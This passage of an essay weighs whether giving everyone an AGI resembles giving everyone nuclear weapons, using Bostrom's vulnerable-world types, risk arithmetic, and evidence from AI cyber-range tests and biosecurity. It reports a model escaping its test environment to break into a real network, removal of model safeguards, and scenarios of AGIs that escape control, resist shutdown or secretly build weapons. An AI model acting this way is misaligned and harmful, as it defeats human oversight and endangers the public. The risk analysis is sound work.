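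Bostrom defines "devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in the world's economic output that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than 7.5% of the people then alive. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false. He also thinks much stronger policing and global governance might stabilize a vulnerable world.

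"Easy nukes" illustrates what he calls a Type-1 vulnerability. This exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. He describes three other types:

- In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have the means to devastate civilization and an incentive to use them. The Cold War would have been like this if whichever superpower struck first could have escaped retaliation.
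- In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the damage adds up. Bostrom's example is a much more severe version of global warming.
- In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology has a hidden danger and causes devastation by accident. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom asks what would have happened if an equally simple mistake had concealed that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

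The comparison between distributed AGI and nuclear weapons concerns Type-1 vulnerability, but AGI could create the other types too. Aguirre's chief executive, who has to use AGI because competitors do, is part of something like a Type-2b problem. A government that expected to win a war with AGI would create a Type-2a problem, and keeping AGI away from the public would do little to prevent it.

### How easy is too easy?

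Bostrom's rule for a Type-1 vulnerability is that the more destructive a single incident is, the harder it can be to cause. A weapon can therefore create one without being as simple as a battery and a piece of glass.

Bostrom begins with "very easy nukes", where anyone, however unskilled, can make a portable hydrogen bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. This would clearly threaten civilization, because hundreds of people acting independently could each destroy a city, even though no single person could destroy hundreds without getting caught. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, which is weaker than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Bostrom thinks this might not threaten civilization. A well-funded terrorist group would be much more dangerous than it is now, but most cities would probably survive.

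He then keeps the five people and the year of work but replaces the bomb with a disease that could kill billions if released in one place. In this case, "moderately easy bio-doom", he expects civilization to be destroyed within a few years, because even though the attack is no easier than before, only one group has to succeed.

The nuclear comparison therefore holds if a sufficiently terrible weapon is possible and an AGI makes the work manageable for a small, determined group. The AGI doesn't have to make mass murder easy or turn everyone into a mass murderer.

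### An illustrative calculation

The argument is easier to examine as a multiplication. The expected number of successful attacks is the number of people with access, multiplied by the share of them who would attack, the share of those who are able to carry out an attack, and the share of those whom nobody stops. The following figures are illustrations, not estimates.

Suppose all 8 billion people have an AGI and one in ten million would use it to attempt mass murder. That makes 800 would-be attackers. If 1% of them can carry out an attack, 8 remain. If the police and other defences stop 90% of those, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.8. If the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − e^(−0.8), or about 55%.

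| Assumptions | Would-be attackers | Able to attack | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 800 | 8 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 10% are able, not 1% | 800 | 80 | 8 | Over 99.9% |
| Defences stop 99%, not 90% | 800 | 8 | 0.08 | 8% |
| One person in 100 million would attack | 80 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 8% |
| All are able and nobody stops them, as with "easy nukes" | 800 | 800 | 800 | Practically certain |

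Whether the world survives depends on how much damage each successful attack does. If each one kills a million people, an expected 0.8 successful attacks would be horrifying, but civilization would continue. It would take 1,200 such attacks to kill 15% of the population. If a single attack can kill billions, there is a 55% chance that civilization is devastated.

The risk also accumulates over time. If the first row describes a single year, the chance of at least one success within five years is 98%. Societies might accept this for attacks on the scale of a bombing, and in effect they already do. For a weapon that could end civilization, the annual chance has to stay close to zero for as long as people have access to it. With eight capable attackers every year, keeping the total risk below 1% for a century would mean stopping all but about one in 80,000 of them.

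These results are sensitive to figures that nobody knows. If the share of willing attackers is ten times smaller, the chance of a success falls to 8%, and if it is ten times larger, success is nearly certain. So the calculation can't predict what would happen if everyone had an AGI, but it does show which assumptions matter. It also shows why two people can start from the same premises and reach opposite conclusions if one expects better defences and the other expects more capable attackers.

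AGI would most directly affect the share of would-be attackers who are able to succeed. The evidence from existing models is mixed. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that by mid-2025 the company's measurements suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. But the trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit from models of the same period. Even a tripling would matter little if almost no would-be attackers could succeed to begin with, but a system as good as a human expert might increase the share by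 much more.

Bostrom counted nine states with nuclear weapons in 2019, and wrote that no terrorist group or other non-state actor is believed ever to have had one. With nine holders in the calculation instead of 8 billion, and a one in ten million chance that each wants destruction for its own sake, the chance that any of them does is about one in a million. The danger from nuclear states comes mostly from their rivalries and mistakes, which affect ordinary leaders too. More than nine people are involved, however. Bostrom cites evidence that, for much of the Cold War, American presidents delegated the authority to launch nuclear weapons several ranks down. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, the plotters held all three of the Soviet Union's "nuclear briefcases". But even a few thousand officers, selected and supervised by their governments, are a much smaller and less varied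 group than the public.

### What the calculation leaves out

Multiplying the shares together assumes that skill is as common among people who want to kill as among everyone else. Amodei thinks it may be less common. Someone who could make a biological weapon today probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a great deal to lose. The rare exceptions include the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who killed people with homemade bombs, and Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have carried out the American anthrax attacks of 2001. Amodei fears that AI will change this by giving "the disturbed loner" the skills of a virologist.

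If he is right, the world has been safer than the number of trained biologists would suggest, and an AGI would reduce that safety. It would most help would-be attackers who lacked the skill, patience or self-control to acquire the expertise themselves.

The calculation also treats the attempts as independent, although attackers would often face the same defences. Suppose all eight capable attackers have to get past the same safeguard, which has a 90% chance of stopping all of them and a 10% chance of stopping none. The expected number of successes is still 0.8, but the chance of at least one falls from 55% to 10%. If the safeguard fails, though, all eight attacks succeed. This is better than eight independent attempts if one attack is enough to end civilization, but worse if the danger lies in many attacks at once. A published method for removing a model's safeguards would be a shared failure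 of this kind, because it would help everyone who had the weights.

People also react to what others do. Bostrom expects that after the first nuclear attack by an individual, more people would think of doing the same. Governments would react too, with searches, arrests and restrictions that they could not have justified beforehand. Imitation would raise the chance of a second attack and precautions would lower it, so the direction of the error is unclear. If the weapon left few survivors, there would be no opportunity for imitation or precautions.

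Finally, attackers can work together. The calculation counts individuals, but Bostrom's moderately easy cases require a team of five. People with such rare motives may struggle to find each other, and any recruit might go to the police. A cult such as Aum Shinrikyo solves this problem by persuading people who would not otherwise have become attackers. An AGI might also partly solve it by doing the work of the missing members.

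### Who has made the comparison?

The best-known version of this comparison comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. At a conference in Toronto on 9 February 2024, he said that releasing large models as open source "is like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", the electronics chain (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, 2024, *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says*). He explained that "bad actors" could fine-tune the models for harmful purposes.

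Hinton was objecting to the release of a model's weights, because of what people can do to a model once they have a copy, and not to all use of powerful AI. He argued again that August that few criminal gangs could afford to train a large model, which can cost more than $100 million, but that a gang can take published weights and adapt them for cyberattacks (Buntz, 2024, *The Godfather of AI weighs in on engineering controls for superintelligent AI*). In December he told an interviewer for the Nobel Prize that AI would soon make it relatively easy to design something like Covid, so that "one crazy person can cause endless chaos", and that released weights made this much easier. He called releasing them "crazy" (*Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, 2024).

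On other questions Hinton rejects the nuclear comparison. Asked about a disarmament treaty for AI on the podcast One Decision, in *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), he answered that AI is "very different from nuclear disarmament". He said nuclear weapons are only good for blowing things up, while AI will be useful in healthcare, education and almost every industry, so people will not stop developing it. He also thinks AI is much harder to monitor, because inspectors would need access to a country's servers and no country would agree to that. But he expects rival countries to cooperate on preventing AI from taking over, just as the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to avoid nuclear war at the height of their rivalry.

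The law professor Lawrence Lessig, who founded Creative Commons and spent years promoting free software, used the comparison to challenge an argument from the free software movement. Its supporters hold that publishing code makes it more secure because more people can find and fix its faults. In Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, Lessig calls this reasoning fallacious for AI, pointing out that nobody proposed to protect the world from nuclear annihilation by giving every country the bomb. He was talking about models more capable than those then available, and he accepted that open models might be the only way for much of the developing world to get AI. He also thought he might stop worrying if developers found ways to disable dangerous models remotely and to prevent people from removing their safeguards.

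Neither man was describing a hosted AGI that the public could use under supervision, for which a bomb is a poor comparison.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The comparison holds best when it concerns how many people have the technology. A small group will almost never include someone who wants to destroy a city, but a group of billions almost certainly will. This applies to any tool that makes such destruction possible.

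The analogy also holds for irreversibility, where AGI may even be worse. A government can find and dismantle a warhead, or give up its whole arsenal, but nobody can retrieve or destroy every copy of weights that thousands of people have downloaded. In that respect a released AGI is more like the knowledge in Bostrom's story, which survives even the collapse of the civilization that discovered it.

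The most obvious difference is that AGI has many peaceful uses. People lose almost nothing by being denied nuclear weapons, but being denied an AGI could deprive them of medical advice, education and a livelihood. AGI is more like the ingredients in Bostrom's story, where anyone can make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and electricity. Every household already has these and uses them for nearly everything, so abolishing them would ruin civilization almost as surely as the explosions. Like electricity, AGI is a general-purpose technology that a few people could put to a terrible use. Its peaceful uses make containment more harmful, but they don't make the terrible use any less likely.

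AGI can also help defenders. It might find a weakness in a computer system before an attacker does, or help design a vaccine. A nuclear weapon can't protect a city from another one, except perhaps by deterring the other's owner. How far AGI's defensive uses offset its danger depends on whether it helps attack or defence more, which is likely to differ between computer security and biology.

The spread of AGI is also much harder to control than the spread of nuclear weapons, because AGI can be copied. Someone who steals an AGI's weights can use them as often as they like and pass copies to everyone they know, whereas a stolen warhead can be used only once. However, defenders can have as many copies as attackers.

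The strongest objection to the comparison is that a finished nuclear weapon can already cause mass destruction, whereas a person who wants to kill with the text, software and designs an AGI produces usually still has to obtain materials, equipment and practical skill. Attacks on computer systems are the main exception, since an AGI could carry them out from beginning to end, but Amodei considers them much less likely than biological attacks to kill people. Giving everyone an AGI is therefore more like giving everyone a team of weapons experts than giving everyone a bomb. How dangerous that would be depends on what else a person needs to make a weapon.

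### Can anything deter an individual?

Deterrence prevents an attack by threatening to punish the attacker. It works only if the attacker can be identified, has something to lose and cares about losing it. A government usually meets these conditions. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Hinton said that a state thinking of making a virus would worry about retaliation and about the virus reaching its own people. He contrasted this with a private attack, which "just requires one crazy guy with a grudge".

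Deterrence would not stop the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, who by definition would act even if they suffered greatly for it. Some attackers may also expect never to be caught. Kaczynski, for example, evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years. A lone attacker also has no cities that a government could threaten in retaliation.

Still, the threat of punishment would work on many of the people who might misuse an AGI. An extortionist wants to live to spend the money. A political group may want to govern the country it is attacking. The experts Amodei describes are easy to deter because they have careers and families to lose. Punishment therefore reduces the share of people who would attack, perhaps greatly, but it doesn't stop those who don't care what happens to them.

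Even these people might not choose the deadliest weapon available. Amodei calls this the best objection to his own fears and says he has rarely seen anyone raise it. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and doesn't resemble the military fantasies that many violent people have. Even with an AI's guidance, it might also take months of careful work, which requires more patience than most disturbed people have.

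Amodei still considers this "very flimsy protection". Motives can change, and ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers have spent a long time preparing. He would bet against an attack as soon as many people are capable of one, but he sees a serious risk over several years and millions of people. The objection is a good reason to assume that only a small share of people would attack, but it is less reassuring when a weapon has to be used only once and the period of risk has no end.

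### Hanson's doubts

The economist Robin Hanson is not convinced that individuals are becoming more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a response to an early version of Bostrom's paper, he observes that many people in the technology world believe small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes and computer hacking, but writes that he has yet to see data showing such a trend for any of these.

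He quotes two people who looked for a trend in how much damage small actors can do. The writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could have 200 or 2,000 years earlier. Anders Sandberg, who studies global catastrophic risks, plotted an index of weapons' lethality, which rose extremely fast up to the hydrogen bomb. But per dollar, nuclear weapons were about as lethal as an AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors.

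Hanson's second objection is about method. He fears that planning around very unlikely disasters will produce bad policy, just as lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law". For every extreme scenario in which the world needs more government, someone can imagine another in which more government causes the catastrophe. Bostrom deliberately writes little about the drawbacks of stronger policing and global governance because, he says, people already know them well. Hanson replies that anyone looking for new benefits of government in the distant future should look for new drawbacks too.

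Some historical evidence supports him. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions on the internet. Congress eventually passed a much narrower version, which covered people who knowingly aided a crime, as the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recount in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Since then, a vast amount of technical information has become available online. If information were the main thing would-be killers lacked, we should have seen the trend that Hanson asks for. But Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that terrorists carried out widespread attacks after the invention of dynamite, which helped bring about an expansion of government surveillance.

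The absence of a trend is good evidence about the past but weaker evidence about AGI, and Sandberg's result helps explain why. Individuals have been unable to obtain heavy weapons because of their cost and the number of skilled people they require. A distributed AGI would supply expert advisers at very little cost. A long period without change would therefore be expected whether or not a sudden change was coming. Hanson's demand for data still puts the burden of proof on people who say that the change is near, and laboratory trials such as the one by Hong and colleagues are the closest thing they have to an answer.

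### Is there an equivalent of enriched uranium?

Another reply to Hanson is that nuclear weapons stayed rare because governments could control the plutonium and enriched uranium needed to make them. Nobody could have kept the principle of the bomb secret for long, as Bostrom's story shows. Kapoor and Narayanan write that even with control over these materials, preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and at times military force. They think AI has no such bottleneck. The main techniques are widely known, and rivals can match the best models within months. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent, but running a downloaded model takes far fewer of them than training it did.

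This makes the AGI itself more like an easy nuke than a real one. Kapoor and Narayanan still don't conclude that the world is in as much danger as Bostrom's. They argue that society should strengthen its defences rather than rely on keeping AI from spreading. Their reason is that even if nothing prevents people from getting an AGI, someone planning a biological attack must still acquire materials, find specialized equipment and apply practical know-how. Governments can intervene at each of those steps, whether or not the attacker had an AI's help.

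Felix Choussat (2025), in *AI and Cheap Weapons*, examines how much protection these steps provide for different weapons. He separates the cost of expertise, which AI can reduce almost to nothing, from the cost of materials and manufacturing. Nuclear weapons would stay expensive even with free expert advice, because of the "irreducible physical costs" of enrichment and large-scale industry. On his account, a distributed AGI would not literally give everyone a nuclear weapon.

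Biological weapons worry Choussat more, because he thinks expertise accounts for most of their cost and that even small groups could afford the rest. His main evidence is Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money but failed with both botulinum toxin and anthrax. Its members had grown a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax without realizing it. Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme, which ran from 1999 until the American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, had similar gaps in knowledge. Choussat believes that better advice would have made Aum's weapons many orders of magnitude more lethal. That is a guess, since nobody can tell how many other obstacles the cult would have met after correcting its first mistakes.

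Choussat argues that AI might find a way around the physical bottleneck for chemical weapons. Governments enforce the ban on these weapons largely by monitoring certain ingredients, and a system with expert knowledge of chemistry could look for alternatives that nobody monitors. He compares this to synthetic drugs. Police have found methamphetamine and fentanyl much harder to suppress than heroin and cocaine because producers can make them from common industrial chemicals rather than a crop. The comparison is a fair warning about lists of controlled substances, though drug producers have a huge market and can afford many failed batches.

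An AGI would not necessarily be able to make Choussat's most frightening examples. One is mirror life, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. Immune systems might fail to recognize them, so they could spread through people, animals and plants. Another is a swarm of insect-sized armed drones. No human expert can make either today, and Choussat himself attributes them to systems with superhuman ability in biology or engineering.

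In the remaining cases, the science already exists and the materials are cheap. A released AGI would remove one of the two main barriers, and public safety would depend on how well governments and suppliers maintain the other. In biology, they were not maintaining it well at the start of 2026. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order supplied a sequence from the 1918 influenza virus. When he wrote, no US federal rule required such companies to check what customers ordered.

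## Could people with AGI defend themselves against others with AGI?

Far more people want to prevent mass murder than to commit it. Supporters of distribution hope that if everyone had an AGI, defenders would have the same expert help as attackers, and their greater numbers would let them stop almost every attack. But defenders could still lose despite their numbers, just as a hundred people can struggle to put out a fire that one person started.

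### What gives attackers or defenders the advantage?

The offense-defense balance is the relative advantage of attacking over defending. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, defines it mainly by the ratio of the resources each side needs to succeed. If defenders must spend $10 to stop every $1 of attack, offense has the advantage, but defenders with a hundred times as much money can still win. The balance also varies between pairs of opponents. The same criminals might have no chance against a large bank but succeed easily against a small clinic.

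Defenders usually have to protect everything, while an attacker needs only one way in. If a company has 1,000 different systems and an AGI uses $100 of computing to examine each one thoroughly, the company would pay $100,000 to examine them all, while a criminal could pick one that looks weak and pay $100. Withers fears that this gap will grow if the best AI becomes more expensive to run. The gap shrinks when defenders can share the work. If 1,000 companies use the same program, its maker can examine it once and send them all the repair.

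Sophisticated cyberattacks have taken months of planning and thousands of hours of labour, which Withers thinks helps to explain why they played a modest part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. An AGI might do the same work in days. It could speed up defence as well, but people may still have to test, approve and install repairs. Defenders therefore depend on warning time, the interval between learning of a threat and suffering the harm. Defenders such as hospitals also have to be more careful than attackers, who may not mind if an unreliable AI crashes the wrong machines.

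If both sides have equally skilled AGIs, the side that can run more copies for longer has an advantage. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Britain's AI Security Institute tested seven models on two simulated cyberattacks. Raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Large companies and governments own far more compute than any terrorist, so this seems to favour defenders.

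Having more compute helps a defender less than it seems, however. The improvement was roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in compute added about the same amount of skill. A defender with 1,000 times an attacker's compute would gain that amount three times over, not 1,000 times the skill. If the defender has to spread the compute evenly over 1,000 targets, each target gets no more than the attacker can concentrate on one.

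### Why well-behaved AGIs might fail to stop dangerous ones

Steve Byrnes (2022) doubts that good AGIs could protect the world from bad ones. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, he argues that attacking is often easier than defending, that defenders may lack resources, and that people may not trust even a well-behaved AGI enough to let it do what defence requires. In some cases, the only good defence is to prevent the dangerous AGI from existing.

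For an example of the problem of trust, suppose a defensive AGI discovers that someone abroad is using another AGI to prepare an attack. Stopping it might mean breaking into foreign computers, which is a crime and could look like an act of war. A well-behaved AGI would ask its owners, who might refuse or spend days consulting lawyers, while the attacker has already decided to break the law and doesn't have to ask anyone.

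Byrnes thinks that better cybersecurity, international coordination and a more resilient society are unlikely to solve these problems. That leaves drastic measures, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building an AGI, entrusting defence to friendly AGIs that people could not correct or shut down, or an enormous defence system built only after a catastrophe. He considers all of these unlikely, partly because responsible people would be reluctant to use AGIs so aggressively.

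Byrnes is writing about AGIs that have escaped human control. If an AGI does only what its user asks, defenders have an extra advantage because they can look for the user, who needs money, has to live somewhere and might fear prison. But the legal limits on defenders and the cost of protecting everything would be the same whether an AGI or a person chose the target.

### The advantage of attacking first

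In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, the alignment researcher Seth Herd (2024) expects disaster even if AGIs obey their owners. He thinks the first AGIs will be obedient, because people who run AGI projects like power and obedience seems easier to build than good values. He then supposes that AGIs become capable of recursive self-improvement, in which each version designs a better one. An owner could tell such an AGI to hide, build automated factories, improve itself until it had a weapon nobody could resist, and attack.

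Herd compares the owners' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if neither had. People who play the game repeatedly can learn to cooperate, because they can punish a betrayal in the next round. In Herd's version, a successful first attack leaves nobody able to retaliate, so there is no next round.

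The danger grows with the number of owners. If, for example, each owner had a 1% chance of attacking in any year, the chance that at least one of five owners would attack is about 5% in the first year and 63% within twenty years. With 1,000 owners, an attack in the first year would be almost certain. Herd thinks the world could survive with a handful of these systems controlled by a few governments, though not indefinitely.

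The obvious solution is a "pivotal act", alignment researchers' term for a single action that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous AGI. The first owner of an AGI might hack into rival projects to sabotage them, then monitor the world for new ones. Herd argued in his original post that this probably wouldn't happen, because it might fail or start a nuclear war, and the people in charge might not dare to try.

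One commenter replied that Herd's position was inconsistent. If the first attack wins, the attacker must be able to stop everyone else from building an AGI that could displace it. A well-meaning owner who acted early could use the same ability to prevent AGI from spreading. If no one has that ability, attacking first doesn't win.

Herd agreed that the two acts need the same capabilities, but he worried about who would use them. He argued that decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction, so they may wait until acting has become even bloodier, while a selfish person would have less trouble giving the order. As he put it, "it tends to be the worst actor that defects first". He also changed his forecast, adding to the post that the first groups with AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act before AGI spread, even if this was risky.

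Herd's answer saves his argument, but the argument now depends on people's willingness to act rather than on what AGIs can do. If he is right, a world with many AGI owners is very dangerous, but his revised forecast also implies that it may never exist, because the first owner would prevent it. The argument also requires more than expert-level AGI. Someone who rents a few computers can't secretly build a robot army, because factories need land, electricity and suppliers. A rival with far more compute could also improve its own AGI faster.

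Herd cites Eli Tyre's more systematic version of the argument, which requires a weapon that favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and that someone can develop and use cheaply or quietly. Attackers will search for such a weapon, which is a reason to expect one, but it may not exist or may be beyond the reach of ordinary users.

### Making buildings safer instead of matches

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, thinks people can change the offense-defense balance by choosing what to invent. In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed "d/acc", or "defensive acceleration", though the "d" also stands for other things. He wants researchers to speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them. Examples include cleaner indoor air, early detection of new diseases, and software mathematically proven to lack certain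 kinds of error.

These technologies suit a world of widely distributed power, because a school can install air filters without permission from a world government. They would also be worth having if AGI turned out to be less dangerous than people fear. But filters and secure software protect nobody until people install them, which takes time. In a follow-up essay in 2025, Buterin suggested that if milder measures proved too weak, governments should be able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment, to give defenders time to prepare. His programme is therefore not an argument for releasing an AGI as soon as someone builds one.

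Fire safety is a well-known example of a society defending itself against something it could not keep from the public. Nielsen points out that people dealt with fire by changing the world around matches, with less flammable materials, building codes, alarms and fire brigades, rather than by putting guardrails on the matches. As of 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, nearly 2% of its economic output, even though people have understood the danger of fire for thousands of years.

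Societies also made some sources of fire safer, which Nielsen's description leaves out. The United States, for instance, has required child-resistant cigarette lighters since 1994. But anyone can still buy matches, and few people die as a result. If AGI is like fire in this respect, a society could distribute it and spend its money on protection.

Fire differs from AGI in important ways. A fire usually destroys one building or neighbourhood, so cities could learn from each disaster and improve their codes over many decades. Unlike a fire, an attacker with an AGI would also look for gaps in the regulations. Nielsen writes that it is much easier to start a fire than to defend against one, and he doesn't offer the example as a reason for calm. His doubts about slow institutions and market-supplied safety apply here too.

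### What do AI-run cyberattacks cost?

The best evidence on the balance between attack and defence comes from computer security, where researchers can let an AI attack a simulated network and record how much the attack costs. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest test so far, a simulated network called Zero Energy that belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. It is better protected than AISI's first networks and has no planted weaknesses. Each model began with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to take control of the company's research systems without human help.

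GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every completed run, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

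Real companies would be harder to attack in some ways. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and no security team watched the network or responded to alarms. One of Windows' main protections was off for technical reasons, and a network configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. On the other hand, Zorz notes that Zero Energy had no real users and none of the outdated equipment that most organizations have. AISI also expects that a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results.

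Other tests show that less ambitious attacks have become cheap. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave models 39 puzzles from hacking competitions. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of them at an average of $1.16 each. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's figures for long attempts on simulated networks, each using 100 million tokens.

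| What the money paid for | Model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over the Zero Energy network, median run | GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 |
| The same | GPT-6 Astra | $429 |
| One long attempt on a simulated network, successful or not | Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | About $85 |
| The same | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | About $46 |
| The same | DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | $1.19 |
| Solving one competition puzzle | GPT-5.5 | $1.16 |

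These costs have mattered only recently. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. The blog post *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (2026) calculated that a human expert would have done the same job more cheaply, quickly and reliably. By December, the median cost for a model to take over a much better defended network was about the price of perhaps an hour or two of an expert's time.

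The security company Irregular argues in *Offense at Scale* that cheap attacks undermine "attacker scarcity", a protection that most organizations don't know they have. A software company with 50 employees rarely faces a skilled intruder because there are few of them and they have more valuable targets. If an AI can do the skilled work for a few hundred dollars, the small company becomes worth attacking. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) adds that an AI could read a victim's documents and tailor the attack to what is most valuable there, which used to be too expensive for each victim.

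Safeguards can keep some of this ability from the public, but only on hosted models. In tests by Kassianik and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at the attack puzzles, while the open-weight DeepSeek v4 Flash refused none. Open-weight models are also improving quickly. The US standards agency NIST reports that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's successor matched a leading closed model from June 2026 on three newer networks, though neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

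Attacks of this kind have also happened outside the laboratory. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists a large espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in late 2025, in which AI did almost all the work, and a reported attack on several government organizations in an Asian country in August 2026. In its third example, from July 2026, a model escaped from its test environment and broke into another company's working network with no human attacker involved. Booz Allen is a consultancy that advises governments on such threats, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

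### Can defenders find and repair flaws in time?

The same skills can protect software if its makers use them first. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a group of large American companies early access to Mythos Preview so that they could search their own products for flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) used public records of software flaws to compare these companies with Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic bars from using its models.

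The companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese companies, and repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that came under attack within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from about 1.4%. The largest decline was in flaws that attackers were already using when the public learned of them, which are the most dangerous because no repair exists yet. Independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, shifted to other companies' software.

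Mosk also found that the *number* of flaws attackers exploited did not change. The share fell because the companies found many more flaws, and attackers did not exploit the additional ones. This is still good news, since publishing a flaw can help criminals as well as customers, but attackers had about as many usable flaws as before.

The study is also limited evidence about distribution, because defenders had the strongest model and attackers had only weaker ones. A period of containment would look like this, with a head start for people who make important software. If everyone had received Mythos Preview on the same day, attackers could have searched for the same flaws at the same time. Mosk also warns that the companies were not a random sample and that his data don't show whether customers installed the repairs.

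Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that AI is finding flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them, and that the number disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 in November, more than double the total for 2025. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to deal with flaws that Mythos had found. Outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration suggest that hurried repairs are breaking things. These reports don't necessarily contradict Mosk's finding about repair times, because his data don't include flaws that a company has found but not yet disclosed. Anthropic reported that within a month its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, most of which they had not yet disclosed.

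AISI had a similar experience on a smaller scale when it used AI to look for weaknesses in its own systems. One model found a serious weakness for under £150, and the whole project used less than £1,000 of computing. But AISI needed its most experienced engineers to separate the important reports from the rest. An AGI would by definition match those engineers and could do much of the sorting, but it would help less with deciding whether to shut down a payment system for an afternoon to install a repair.

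More computing may also help some kinds of defence less than it helps attack. Kassianik and colleagues asked models to solve hacking puzzles and to investigate recorded break-ins at a fictional company. Raising DeepSeek v4 Flash's budget from $0.80 to $2.10 per puzzle increased its success rate from 76.1% to 86.4%. Doubling its budget for the investigations from $2.10 to $4.20 per question increased its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The best model scored 93.9% on the investigations for less than $30 in total, so good defence need not be expensive. But the questions had been public for years, and some models may have learned the answers in training.

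The benefits of AI defence are also likely to be uneven. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes organizations with little money and old systems, which would face stronger attackers but could not use AI to defend themselves. The same would be true of countries that can't afford the best models or whose access another government has cut off. Distribution would help with access, which is one of the better arguments for it, but a town hospital with a free AGI would still need someone to replace its twenty-year-old computers.

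### Defending against an engineered disease

A software company can send a repair to a billion machines in a day, but nobody can protect a billion people from a new disease that quickly. Moderna finalized the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of the virus's genome being published, but American regulators did not authorize it until December. Most of the delay came from testing and manufacturing. An AGI might plan better trials and run factories more efficiently, but it could save little time on the design, which had already taken only days.

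Warning time also matters more for a disease, because the attack grows by itself. If the number of infections doubles every three days, detecting the outbreak a month earlier would mean dealing with about a thousandth as many. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. This is weak evidence compared with the measurements from computer security, where researchers can repeat an attack a dozen times without hurting anyone.

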